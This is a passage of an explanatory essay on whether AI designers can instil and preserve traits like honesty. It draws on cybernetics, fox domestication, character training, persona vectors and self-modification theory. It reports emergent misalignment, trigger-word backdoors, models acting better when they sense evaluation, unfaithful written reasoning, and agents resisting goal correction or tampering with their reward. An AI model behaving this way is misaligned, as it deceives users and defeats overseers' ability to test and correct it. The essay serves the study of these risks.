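Large language models may already have learned most of these assumptions. Novels, court judgments and letters to advice columns are full of people explaining what they wanted and where they went wrong. A model trained to predict such writing can generate the explanation that Kasparov wanted to win. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that moral ratings of 464 scenarios by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, correlated almost perfectly (0.95) with average human ratings. Some of the scenarios may have been in its training data, and averages hide disagreement, but a model that had learned nothing about human values could hardly have matched those ratings so closely.

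Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies here, because writing is also behaviour. A machine could in principle treat "I wish I hadn't called" as just another thing Alice does, with no bearing on what she wants. To learn from the sentence, it has to assume that people who express regret usually mean it. But that assumption is modest, and it lets the machine draw on an enormous amount of evidence. In practice, then, people's inability to write down their values in full may not make it much harder for a machine to learn them.

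In 2023 the writer Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that models such as GPT-4 had made it look much easier to specify human values than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had once suggested. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. The two claims are compatible, because Barnett was discussing whether a machine can be given an accurate account of human values, while Yudkowsky was discussing whether it will act on that account.

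Designers who want an honest AI might find that it understands honesty better than they can define it, and they would still have to make it speak honestly. A language model that predicts human writing well must be able to continue a con artist's letter as convincingly as an honest one, so it needs to know the difference between them. That knowledge doesn't by itself make the model honest. A swindler who courts lonely widows may know better than their friends do what they long for, and he uses that knowledge to rob them.

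## Does giving a system a trait require understanding it?

According to the control premise, nobody can give a system a trait directly without understanding both the system and the trait. Engineering seems to offer exceptions. In 1788 James Watt fitted a governor to a steam engine to keep its speed steady. As the engine speeds up, two weights on a spinning shaft swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. Watt knew what a steady speed was and that less steam meant less speed, but he had no theory of how heat becomes motion. Physicists began to develop one only in the 1820s.

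A pessimist can reply that speed is an unusually simple trait. He can also cite two theorems from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, that seem to set minimum requirements for a controller.

### Twelve infections and four drugs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treated control as a game. One player chooses a disturbance. The other sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome of each combination. Suppose a doctor has four drugs and must treat twelve different infections.

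Ashby's law of requisite variety holds on one condition: under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. So if the doctor gave everybody the same drug, the twelve infections would leave her patients in twelve different states. The law then follows in three steps:

1. Any one drug produces a given outcome for at most one infection.
2. With four drugs, a given outcome can occur for at most four infections.
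3. There are twelve infections, so there must be at least 12/4 = 3 different outcomes.

To bring all her patients to the same state, she would need at least twelve drugs. In general, if there are *r* disturbances and *c* responses, at least *r/c* outcomes remain. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety", where variety means the number of different possibilities. If a superintelligence can do a trillion different things and its owners have a hundred ways to respond, control might seem hopeless under this law.

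But real drugs do not meet the condition, because one antibiotic can cure several infections. Ashby also covered the case where each outcome can occur up to *k* times under the same response. The minimum then falls to *r/(kc)*. If each drug cures three of the 12 infections, the minimum is 12/(3 × 4) = 1, and four drugs that each cure a different three will cure everybody.

Whether outcomes repeat also depends on how finely people count them. Twelve cured patients are twelve outcomes to someone who cares about their differences in weight, temperature and mood, but one outcome to someone who only wants them cured. Designers who want an honest AI can likewise count an enormous number of different answers as a single outcome, "honest", so the law limits them much less than the trillion possibilities suggest.

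Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* argues that a controller doesn't always need as much variety as the disturbances it faces, contrary to the popular version of the law. A bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, but that is enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment. An off switch is a more extreme case, because one response brings every state of a machine to the same outcome. One response may not be enough if the machine can react to the switch in many ways, for instance by copying itself elsewhere first.

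### What a good regulator has to contain

The second theorem is the good regulator theorem, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited as a reason to doubt that people could control a superintelligence. The proof establishes less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, imagined a system whose state varies at random and a regulator that sees the state and responds. The two together determine the outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

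H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. If two outcomes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. At 70% and 30% it is 0.88, and when one outcome is certain it is zero.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B.
2. If A is at least as common as B overall, the regulator could lower the entropy by always picking the response that leads to A.
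3. So an optimal regulator never mixes responses in this way. In each state, every response it uses leads to the same outcome.
4. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator can settle on one of them and lose nothing. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". They accept that other optimal regulators need not be models, and say only that those are unnecessarily complex.

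The Good Regulator Theorem uses "model" loosely, even for the simplest regulators. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a regulator's response may be the same in every state. By that standard, a night-watchman who locks the door every evening whatever the weather would count as a model of the weather. A regulator can also achieve low entropy and still fail at its task. The article borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit. In the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader imagines a regulator that could clear rubbish from the streets with mixed results, but gets a more predictable outcome by letting the rubbish pile up. Others reply that "good" here means only "regular", and that designers may choose which variable to make regular.

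Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the original paper doesn't prove the claim in its title, and they prove a replacement that needs very few assumptions. Whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. In this sense every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial, and it depends partly on how the observer describes the agent.

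How much a controller needs to know depends on how many different responses the task requires. Suppose a machine has a thousand possible states and its owner cares only whether the state is safe. If one response makes every unsafe state safe, the owner needs to ask only one yes-or-no question, whether the current state is safe. Identifying the exact state would take about ten such questions.

Measuring the trait may be the hard part, though. Nobody has an instrument that responds to honesty as directly as the weights in Watt's governor responded to engine speed. A more defensible control premise is therefore that designers need a reliable test for the trait and a way to change the system based on the result. If they have both, they don't need to understand the mechanism.

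### Foxes bred without knowledge of their genes

Animal breeders have worked this way for thousands of years. The best-documented case began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness at an institute in Novosibirsk. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described its first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

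The researchers started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from a commercial fur farm. Every month, from when a cub was one month old until it was six or seven months old, they offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. They then graded the young foxes. Those in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle put up with handling, and those at the top wagged their tails and whined. The researchers usually let no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from inheritance.

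By the sixth generation, some cubs were so eager for human company that the researchers had to add a new class, the "elite". Elite cubs made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth. Trut put the share at 70 to 80% after about forty years and 45,000 foxes. The researchers also swapped cubs and transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, and found that the cubs' behaviour resembled that of their genetic parents.

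Belyaev had a theory that tameness was connected with hormones, but he could not have named a gene involved. Scientists did not publish the fox's genome until 2018. Anna Kukekova and colleagues then compared tame, aggressive and ordinary farm foxes and found 103 genomic regions of interest, but that is far from explaining how any of them makes a fox friendly. The breeders still produced the trait they chose, using a test that took a few minutes and the knowledge that offspring resemble their parents. This is a clear counterexample to the control premise as it stands.

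The breeders may also have produced traits they did not choose. Trut reported that 12.4% of the tame foxes had a white patch on the head, against 0.7% of ordinary farm foxes, and that 9.4% had curled tails, against 0.8%. Floppy ears, the feature people mention most often, were rare in both groups (0.23% and 0.17%). Many biologists took these changes as evidence that selecting for tameness alone also produces a set of other traits.

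Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. Photographs taken at the farms decades before Belyaev began show friendly foxes and foxes with white patches. If the features were already there, they may have become common because the breeding population was small, not because they are tied to tameness. Trut and two colleagues replied that Belyaev's foxes were very different from the Canadian ones.

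The dispute is about the side effects and the starting point, not whether selection made the foxes tamer. If Trut is right, a designer who changes one trait without understanding the mechanism should expect others to change too.

The breeders also had advantages that the makers of a seed AI might lack. A fox doesn't know that its behaviour at the cage door decides whether it breeds, so it has no reason to behave differently there. A fox that turned out badly did little harm beyond biting somebody's glove, and the breeders could try again the next year.

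### Training a character

Language models are more like the foxes than like Watt's engine. Engineers write the training program, but training sets the billions of numerical weights that produce the model's answers. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, the neuroscientists Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) compare today's AI to electricity between 1800, when Volta built his battery, and Maxwell's theory of the 1860s. In that period, people could make useful electrical devices but couldn't explain why they worked.

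Companies already use training to give chatbots traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness, which they call character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first complete open method. They gave eleven characters to each of three small models. One character was loving, one was sarcastic, and one was a saboteur that hid bad advice in helpful-sounding answers. For each character, they worked in three stages:

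1. They wrote about ten sentences in the first person describing the character.
2. A larger model read the sentences and answered a set of questions in character, while the small model answered the same questions without seeing them. Training made the small model more likely to give the first kind of answer and less likely to give the second.
3. The partly trained model produced 12,000 texts, in which it described its own character or talked with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it on these.

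To measure the effect, the researchers repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had another model guess its choice. They then ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training (1 would mean the same order) and 0.87 after all three had been given the loving character. Ten sentences had led three differently built models to prefer much the same traits, including some that the sentences never mentioned.

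The characters were also fairly robust. In one test, the untrained model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model wrote the second. A program then tried to recognise the character from the second answer. It scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models, where 1 is perfect. Without the third stage of training, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

This is good evidence that designers can give a model a broad manner without knowing which weights produce it, but weaker evidence about honesty. The character that Maiya and colleagues describe as candid and willing to tell hard truths did not clearly improve scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores fell from 45.9% to 42.9% in one model and from 54.7% to 47.9% in another, and barely changed in the third. TruthfulQA partly measures knowledge, so the models may not have become less honest,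 but sounding candid did not make them more accurate. The same model also taught the traits and judged them, and the researchers warn that relying on models as judges risks circularity.

### Finding a direction for a trait

Persona vectors offer a way to change a trait from inside the model. As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a trait often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, and that researchers can find the direction from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary words. They collect answers that show the trait and answers that do not, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. If *v* is the result and *h* the model's activation at some point, they can replace *h* with

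h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025) and tested it mainly on evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up, in two models with seven and eight billion weights. They could also use the vectors to measure traits. The position of a model's activations along a vector, taken just before an answer began, correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. When further training moved a model along a vector, the size of the movement correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in its behaviour.

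A gauge like this is closer to Watt's spinning weights than to anything the fox breeders had, but it is crude. When Maiya and colleagues compared their trained characters with ones produced by adding a vector, a judge found the trained versions more coherent in 78 to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. A vector's accuracy also depends on researchers sorting the examples correctly. If they cannot tell a subtly misleading answer from an honest one, they will put some in the wrong group, and the vector will reflect that error.

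### When narrow training changes everything else

In the cases so far, the designers got roughly the trait they had chosen, but training can also produce a trait that nothing in the training data mentions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The retrained model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued that AI should enslave humanity.

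In a second version, the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. Most found the real ones very surprising, so even people who train models professionally had not known what this training would do.

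Others have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even data that looks harmless. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models, each trained separately on thirteen such datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 questions, leaving out any that fell within the subject of the training. For each kind, they measured the shift

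Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now always misbehaves. A model that deceived on 60% of the questions before training and 77% afterwards would have a shift of 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. (The rates for deception were high from the start.)

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
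| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

These are five of the eight models. The same procedure badly damaged one and left another unaffected, and model size did not explain the difference. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the unaffected model did not change because their training method reached fewer of its parts. Ministral also lost some general ability, so part of its shift may be incompetence. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so luck may account for some of the variation. But training on the same prompts with good answers produced almost no shift, so the bad answers were responsible.

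Their results also show how a short test can miss a change. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of zero on Betley's original eight questions, but the longer test found an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. After training on one set of wrong mathematical answers, the rate was also zero, but the shift in deception was 0.31.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. A team at OpenAI found a pattern of activations in GPT-4o that it linked to morally bad characters in the training text, and argued that narrow training strengthens this "persona". Others explain the effect by the intent the data implies, or by the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against each other. The effect seems partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues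 (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

People can sometimes undo the damage without being able to explain it. The OpenAI team restored its model's behaviour with a few hundred good examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a more mixed result. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then added a vector for honesty taken from the undamaged model, which restored honesty but did not fully correct whatever else had gone wrong. Depending on the version of the method, the honesty score rose to 74.6% or 79.4%, but 20.8% or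 24.2% of the answers were still misaligned.

Emergent misalignment is evidence both for and against the control premise. Designers can change a model's traits without understanding it, since they can do so by accident. But to add one particular trait and no others, they need to know how the model will generalise from its training, and at present people mostly find that out afterwards.

### How much of the inside people can read

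Interpretability, the study of how a trained model's internal workings produce its behaviour, might eventually let them know beforehand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another, then combined the results. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. They judged that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

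Some of the explanations have become very detailed, but even a simple behavior can take a team of specialists to explain. Later in 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues worked out the mechanism the same model uses to decide where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so it has to keep count of the characters. It represents the count as a position along a curve, and compares this with the width of the line by rotating one curve against another.

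Interpretability has also helped people find a deliberately hidden trait. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. However, the successful teams knew there was probably something to find, and one of them succeeded mainly by searching the training data.

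Researchers differ on how fully they can understand the inner workings of AI models. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That December, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was shifting from trying to fully reverse-engineer models, because progress had been disappointing, to narrower problems where it could measure success.

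Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. This reasoning does not always show how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases where a model used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. A designer therefore cannot assume that written reasoning will become better evidence as models improve.

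### Situations that nobody has tested

Without a reliable way to see inside a model, people have to judge its traits mainly by its record. Suppose testers ask a model 3,000 questions and it answers all of them honestly. If it lied in one of every thousand answers on average, it would still have a 5% chance of passing, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. So the testers can be fairly confident that it lies less than once per thousand answers, but if it gives ten million answers a day, it could still tell thousands of lies a day.

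The calculation also assumes that the later questions resemble the test questions. Betley and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly. They trained a version of their model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger word appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers to the general questions about 50% of the time with the word and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so running more tests without the word would not have revealed the problem. Tests can also miss misbehavior when nobody has deliberately planted a trigger. Domingues and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which some common remedies for emergent misalignment left models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training.

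An AI, unlike a fox, can behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in an evaluation. When researchers suppressed the activations connected with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Its good test results therefore partly reflected how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

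Testers could not stage in advance some of the most important situations a self-improving AI would face, such as the first time it is able to prevent people from correcting it. A convincing imitation would have to fool a system that may be better than its testers at spotting imitations. To predict what the AI would do, people would need to understand the mechanism behind its good behaviour or have some other reason to think that the new situation is like earlier ones.

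Steam engineers met a milder version of this problem. As they built larger engines and more sensitive governors in the nineteenth century, some engines began to "hunt", speeding up and slowing down without settling. Governors of the same basic design had worked for decades, so engineers could not have predicted the problem from past performance. In 1868 James Clerk Maxwell worked out mathematically which governors would be stable. Until then, engineers had to run the engine to find out, which was safe because they could always shut off the steam.

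## Can a system that rewrites itself keep its original traits?

Steam engineers built every governor themselves, whereas most versions of a self-improving AI would be built by earlier versions. Even if the designers cannot follow the rewrites, the trait they gave the first version could survive, because the system might have its own reasons to preserve it.

### Why a system might protect its goals

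The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave such a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters it to enjoy burning them. The altered agent would destroy the books the original wanted to keep. An agent that foresees this will resist the alteration, as it would resist any other threat to its books. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both allowed exceptions. For example, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge if that would deter others from attacking it.

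If the argument works, designers who give the seed the right goal don't need to read any of its rewrites. The system will have goal stability, meaning that it keeps the same goals as it modifies itself. But it must have a definite goal to compare possible successors against, and it must foresee what each successor would do. The goal must also be right from the start, because the system will preserve a mistaken goal just as carefully. A language model may have a collection of sometimes conflicting dispositions instead of a definite goal, and Omohundro's argument doesn't settle which of them would prevail if the model redesigned itself.

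The argument also applies only to goals, not to traits in general. Suppose a seed's goal is to solve its customers' problems, and its designers added honesty as a separate rule. Whenever a lie would solve a problem faster, the system has a reason to drop the rule. Yampolskiy reports a related worry that, as an AI becomes more rational and rids itself of biases, it might remove the constraints its programmers gave it.

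Making honesty part of the goal helps only if the designers have defined it well. If the rule forbids the system only from saying what its records mark as false, a redesigned version that marks nothing as false counts as honest. The system could foresee everything about that redesign, judge it by its present goal and approve it. It would have no reason to notice that anything had gone wrong.

### A chess program that can edit its goal

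Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In one example, an intelligent agent plays chess by typing its moves, and its utility function rewards it for winning. The agent discovers a bug that lets it instead type a command to replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1.

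Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the agent would win 60% of its games if it left its goal alone, and 5% if it stopped caring about chess. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would expect these average scores per game:

| Agent | Whose goal does it score by? | Whose moves does it expect? | Score if it edits | Score if it doesn't |
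|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future self's | Its present self's | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ignorant | Its present self's | Its present self's | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present self's | Its future self's | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the edit would change how it plays, so it is indifferent and might make the edit by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse.

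Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version will also choose perfectly by the original utility function. The agent can still make changes that do no harm by that standard, such as speeding up its code. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) required the agent to modify itself only when it expected a strict gain, but their proof shows that this restriction is unnecessary.

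Menezes (2016) uses a sliding-tile puzzle to reach the opposite conclusion in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*. A program earns 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses one for each move, so the best possible score on a two-move puzzle is 98. If the program can replace its scoring rule with one that always returns infinity, it gets a higher score by doing so and never touches the tiles again. Menezes argues that no safeguard could prevent this, because a superintelligence could by definition get around any barrier people build.

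He may be right about barriers, but the program also needs a reason to make the edit. It prefers an infinite score only if it judges the edit by the new rule, as a hedonistic agent would. The old rule gives the edit no value, so his conclusion holds for only one kind of design. Everitt and colleagues warn that common methods of training by reward could lead to that design, and they don't share his confidence that the result would be inert. Such a system might care only about surviving to enjoy its score, which could make it hard to stop.

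They point out limits to their own result. A realistic agent keeps its utility function but might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist correction. And if they meant the agent to learn its goal gradually, it may freeze the goal at an early stage, since further learning would lead its future self away from its current goal. A designer who is unsure how to define honesty would want that learning to continue.

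### When the agent makes small mistakes

The proof also assumes an agent that always picks the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if its choices are only nearly the best. They let ε stand for the most value that its choices can lose, as measured at the start. The agent can earn up to 1 at each step and cares less about later steps, giving each one γ times the weight of the step before. The most it can hope for is then 1/(1 − γ). After *t* steps of possible self-modification, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as large as

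min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

If γ = 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10. With ε = 0.01, it initially risks losing 0.1% of that total. The possible loss grows to about 1% by step 23, about 10% by step 45, and the full amount by step 67.

This happens because the agent discounts the future. Seen from the first step, a total loss that begins at step 67 counts for only 10 × 0.9^66, which is just under 0.01. So a rewrite that ruins everything from step 67 on is one of the small mistakes the agent is allowed to make. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the same thousandfold growth takes nearly 700 steps.

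Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect choice. Suppose the agent always picks the best action according to its utility function, but that function is off by up to ε = 0.01 at each step. Tětek and colleagues show that the agent can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2, or 2% of the total, when the discount factor γ is 0.9. This limit does not grow with the number of rewrites, because the agent never makes a change that looks harmful under its nearly correct utility function.

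Designers who can't define honesty exactly can rely on the theorem only if their utility function is nearly correct in every possible situation, including those that nobody has imagined. The definition that relied on marked records didn't meet this condition, because it was badly wrong for the tenth version after being nearly correct for the first nine.

Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and say that not every such agent will perform this badly. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it from outside. Their result therefore removes the guarantee that perfect rationality seemed to offer, but it does not show that drift is likely.

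### Proof before every change

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a design for a self-improving system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. It searches for such proofs while it works. When it finds one, it makes the rewrite, which may alter any part of the program, including the proof search. *Model-based Utility Functions* quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine can change its utility function only if it first proves that the change is useful "according to the present utility function."

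Nobody has built a fully general Gödel machine. Useful proofs about complicated programs are very hard to find, and a proof is reliable only if its assumptions about the hardware and the outside world are correct. Some later systems named after the Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another difficulty for any agent that relies on proof to approve its successors. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

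Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let P be any statement, such as "this action is safe". One would like T to include the principle that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem is that T can prove this principle for P only if T can prove P anyway. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let S be the sentence "If T proves S, then P."
2. Suppose that T proves S. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T can also prove that T proves S. From these two results it can derive P. T can reproduce this reasoning, so T proves "If T proves S, then T proves P."
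3. Now suppose that T also proves the principle "If T proves P, then P."
4. Joining the two statements gives "If T proves S, then P." That is S itself, so T has now proved S.
5. T can prove that it has done so, and P follows.

P could be any statement, so if T proved the principle for every statement, it would prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

Suppose Version 1 of an AI acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. It is considering handing control to Version 2, which follows the same rule with the same T but finds proofs faster.

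1. Version 1 cannot work out all of Version 2's actions in advance, for the same reason that Deep Blue's programmers could not work out its moves. It has to reason about them in general.
2. It can prove that Version 2 will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that the action really will be safe, it needs the principle that whatever T proves safe is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it could have proved safe one by one.

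So Version 1 cannot approve Version 2 by a general argument, even though they share every axiom. Version 2 may be trustworthy, but Version 1 has no proof of it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot even affirm that the reasoning it used before the change was sound.

The problem also extends to agents that don't search for formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it from three ordinary assumptions about knowledge: that an agent knows whatever it can prove, that it knows what it knows, and that if it knows both A and "if A then B", it knows B. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include all three, and become inconsistent once agents can consider sentences like S. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

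### Ways round Löb's theorem

A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound. If Version 1 uses a system T plus the axiom that T is sound, it can approve a Version 2 that uses T alone. But Version 2 would then need a Version 3 that uses something weaker still. Designers could start with a hundred extra axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound, but this method would stop working after a hundred handovers.

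Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid the decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes the results as endless chains of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next by a proof, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. For some cases, the paper also suggests the simpler solution of restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

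Letting agents trust their successors freely causes a different problem. In an example Yudkowsky discussed in 2013, an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, no matter when. If it can assume that its successor will do this, it can leave the job to the successor. Every later agent can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

The computer scientist Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that every change to a self-modifying program carry its own proof, so that people can prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. This avoids Löb's obstacle if a fixed checker tests each change against a fixed specification, because the checker never has to verify a successor to itself. Yampolskiy asked whether a self-improving system would need unchanging parts like this, and compared them to stretches of DNA that have stayed almost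 the same across many species as they evolved.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, doubts that a superintelligence would leave such parts alone. He represents an update and a test of sameness as mathematical operations and asks whether their order matters. If it doesn't, the update has preserved the distinctions that the test relies on. If the update can also alter the test, the order may matter, and there may be no fixed standard by which the new system counts as the same one. This is a problem for a system that has only its own standards. Perrier notes that ordinary software gets its identity from outside, for instance from a company's records of each version. A company could keep its honesty test where the system can't change it and apply it to every version, but the hundredth version might no longer have the kind of records that the test was written to examine.

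The obstacle looks less serious for agents that don't insist on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities. An agent can, without contradiction, be 99% confident that its successor's conclusions are right. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Roughly speaking, their algorithm learns to trust its own later estimates. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, and they don't specify how long that is.

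Demski and colleagues study when an agent has no motive to change a set of its own properties. They say such properties "tile" because they repeat from one moment to the next, like tiles on a floor. They prove a tiling result for an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once, provided that an agent's rewards depend only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. They find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses only once, so no version of it has to trust another.

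An agent that makes its choices one at a time has to trust the choices it makes at other times, and it may fail to. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it is 80% sure that its other choice is red, then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × $10 = $2. So it presses red, and may end up with $5 when it could have had $10. An agent that noticed this would have a reason to rewrite itself. To prove that an agent that chooses this way won't want to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that situations like this never arise. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and present their results as sketches.

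Even then, the theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to change. It may be indifferent, like the ignorant chess player, and so it can still change. Löb's theorem and the incomplete attempts to get around it are therefore good reasons to doubt that anyone can guarantee stable goals, but weaker evidence that traits will be lost. An AI built by training would probably judge its successors by testing them, as people do now, and it would sometimes be wrong.

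### Losing a trait and getting it back

If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of removing a trait, the trait has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. If the chance of loss is 0.1%, the trait has about a 90% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites and about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. As long as the chance of loss stays the same and nothing restores the trait, it will almost certainly disappear eventually.

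The rate of loss might fall over time, because a system that gets better at everything else might also get better at checking its successors. If the chance of loss starts at 1% per rewrite and halves after every ten rewrites, the trait has about an 82% chance of surviving forever.

Somebody might also repair the damage. Let *a* be the chance that a rewrite loses the trait when it is present, and *b* the chance that a step restores it when it is absent. If *p* is the probability that the trait is present now, the probability after one more step is

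p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Whatever the starting point, the probability that the trait is present settles at *b*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.09, that is 90%. Over a thousand rewrites, the system would lose its honesty about nine times, for about eleven rewrites each time.

Whether that is tolerable depends on what a dishonest version can do in eleven rewrites. If the system blocks all further repair one out of every ten times it loses the trait, there is about a 60% chance that the trait is gone for good after a thousand rewrites. These figures are only illustrations, but they show where optimists and pessimists disagree.

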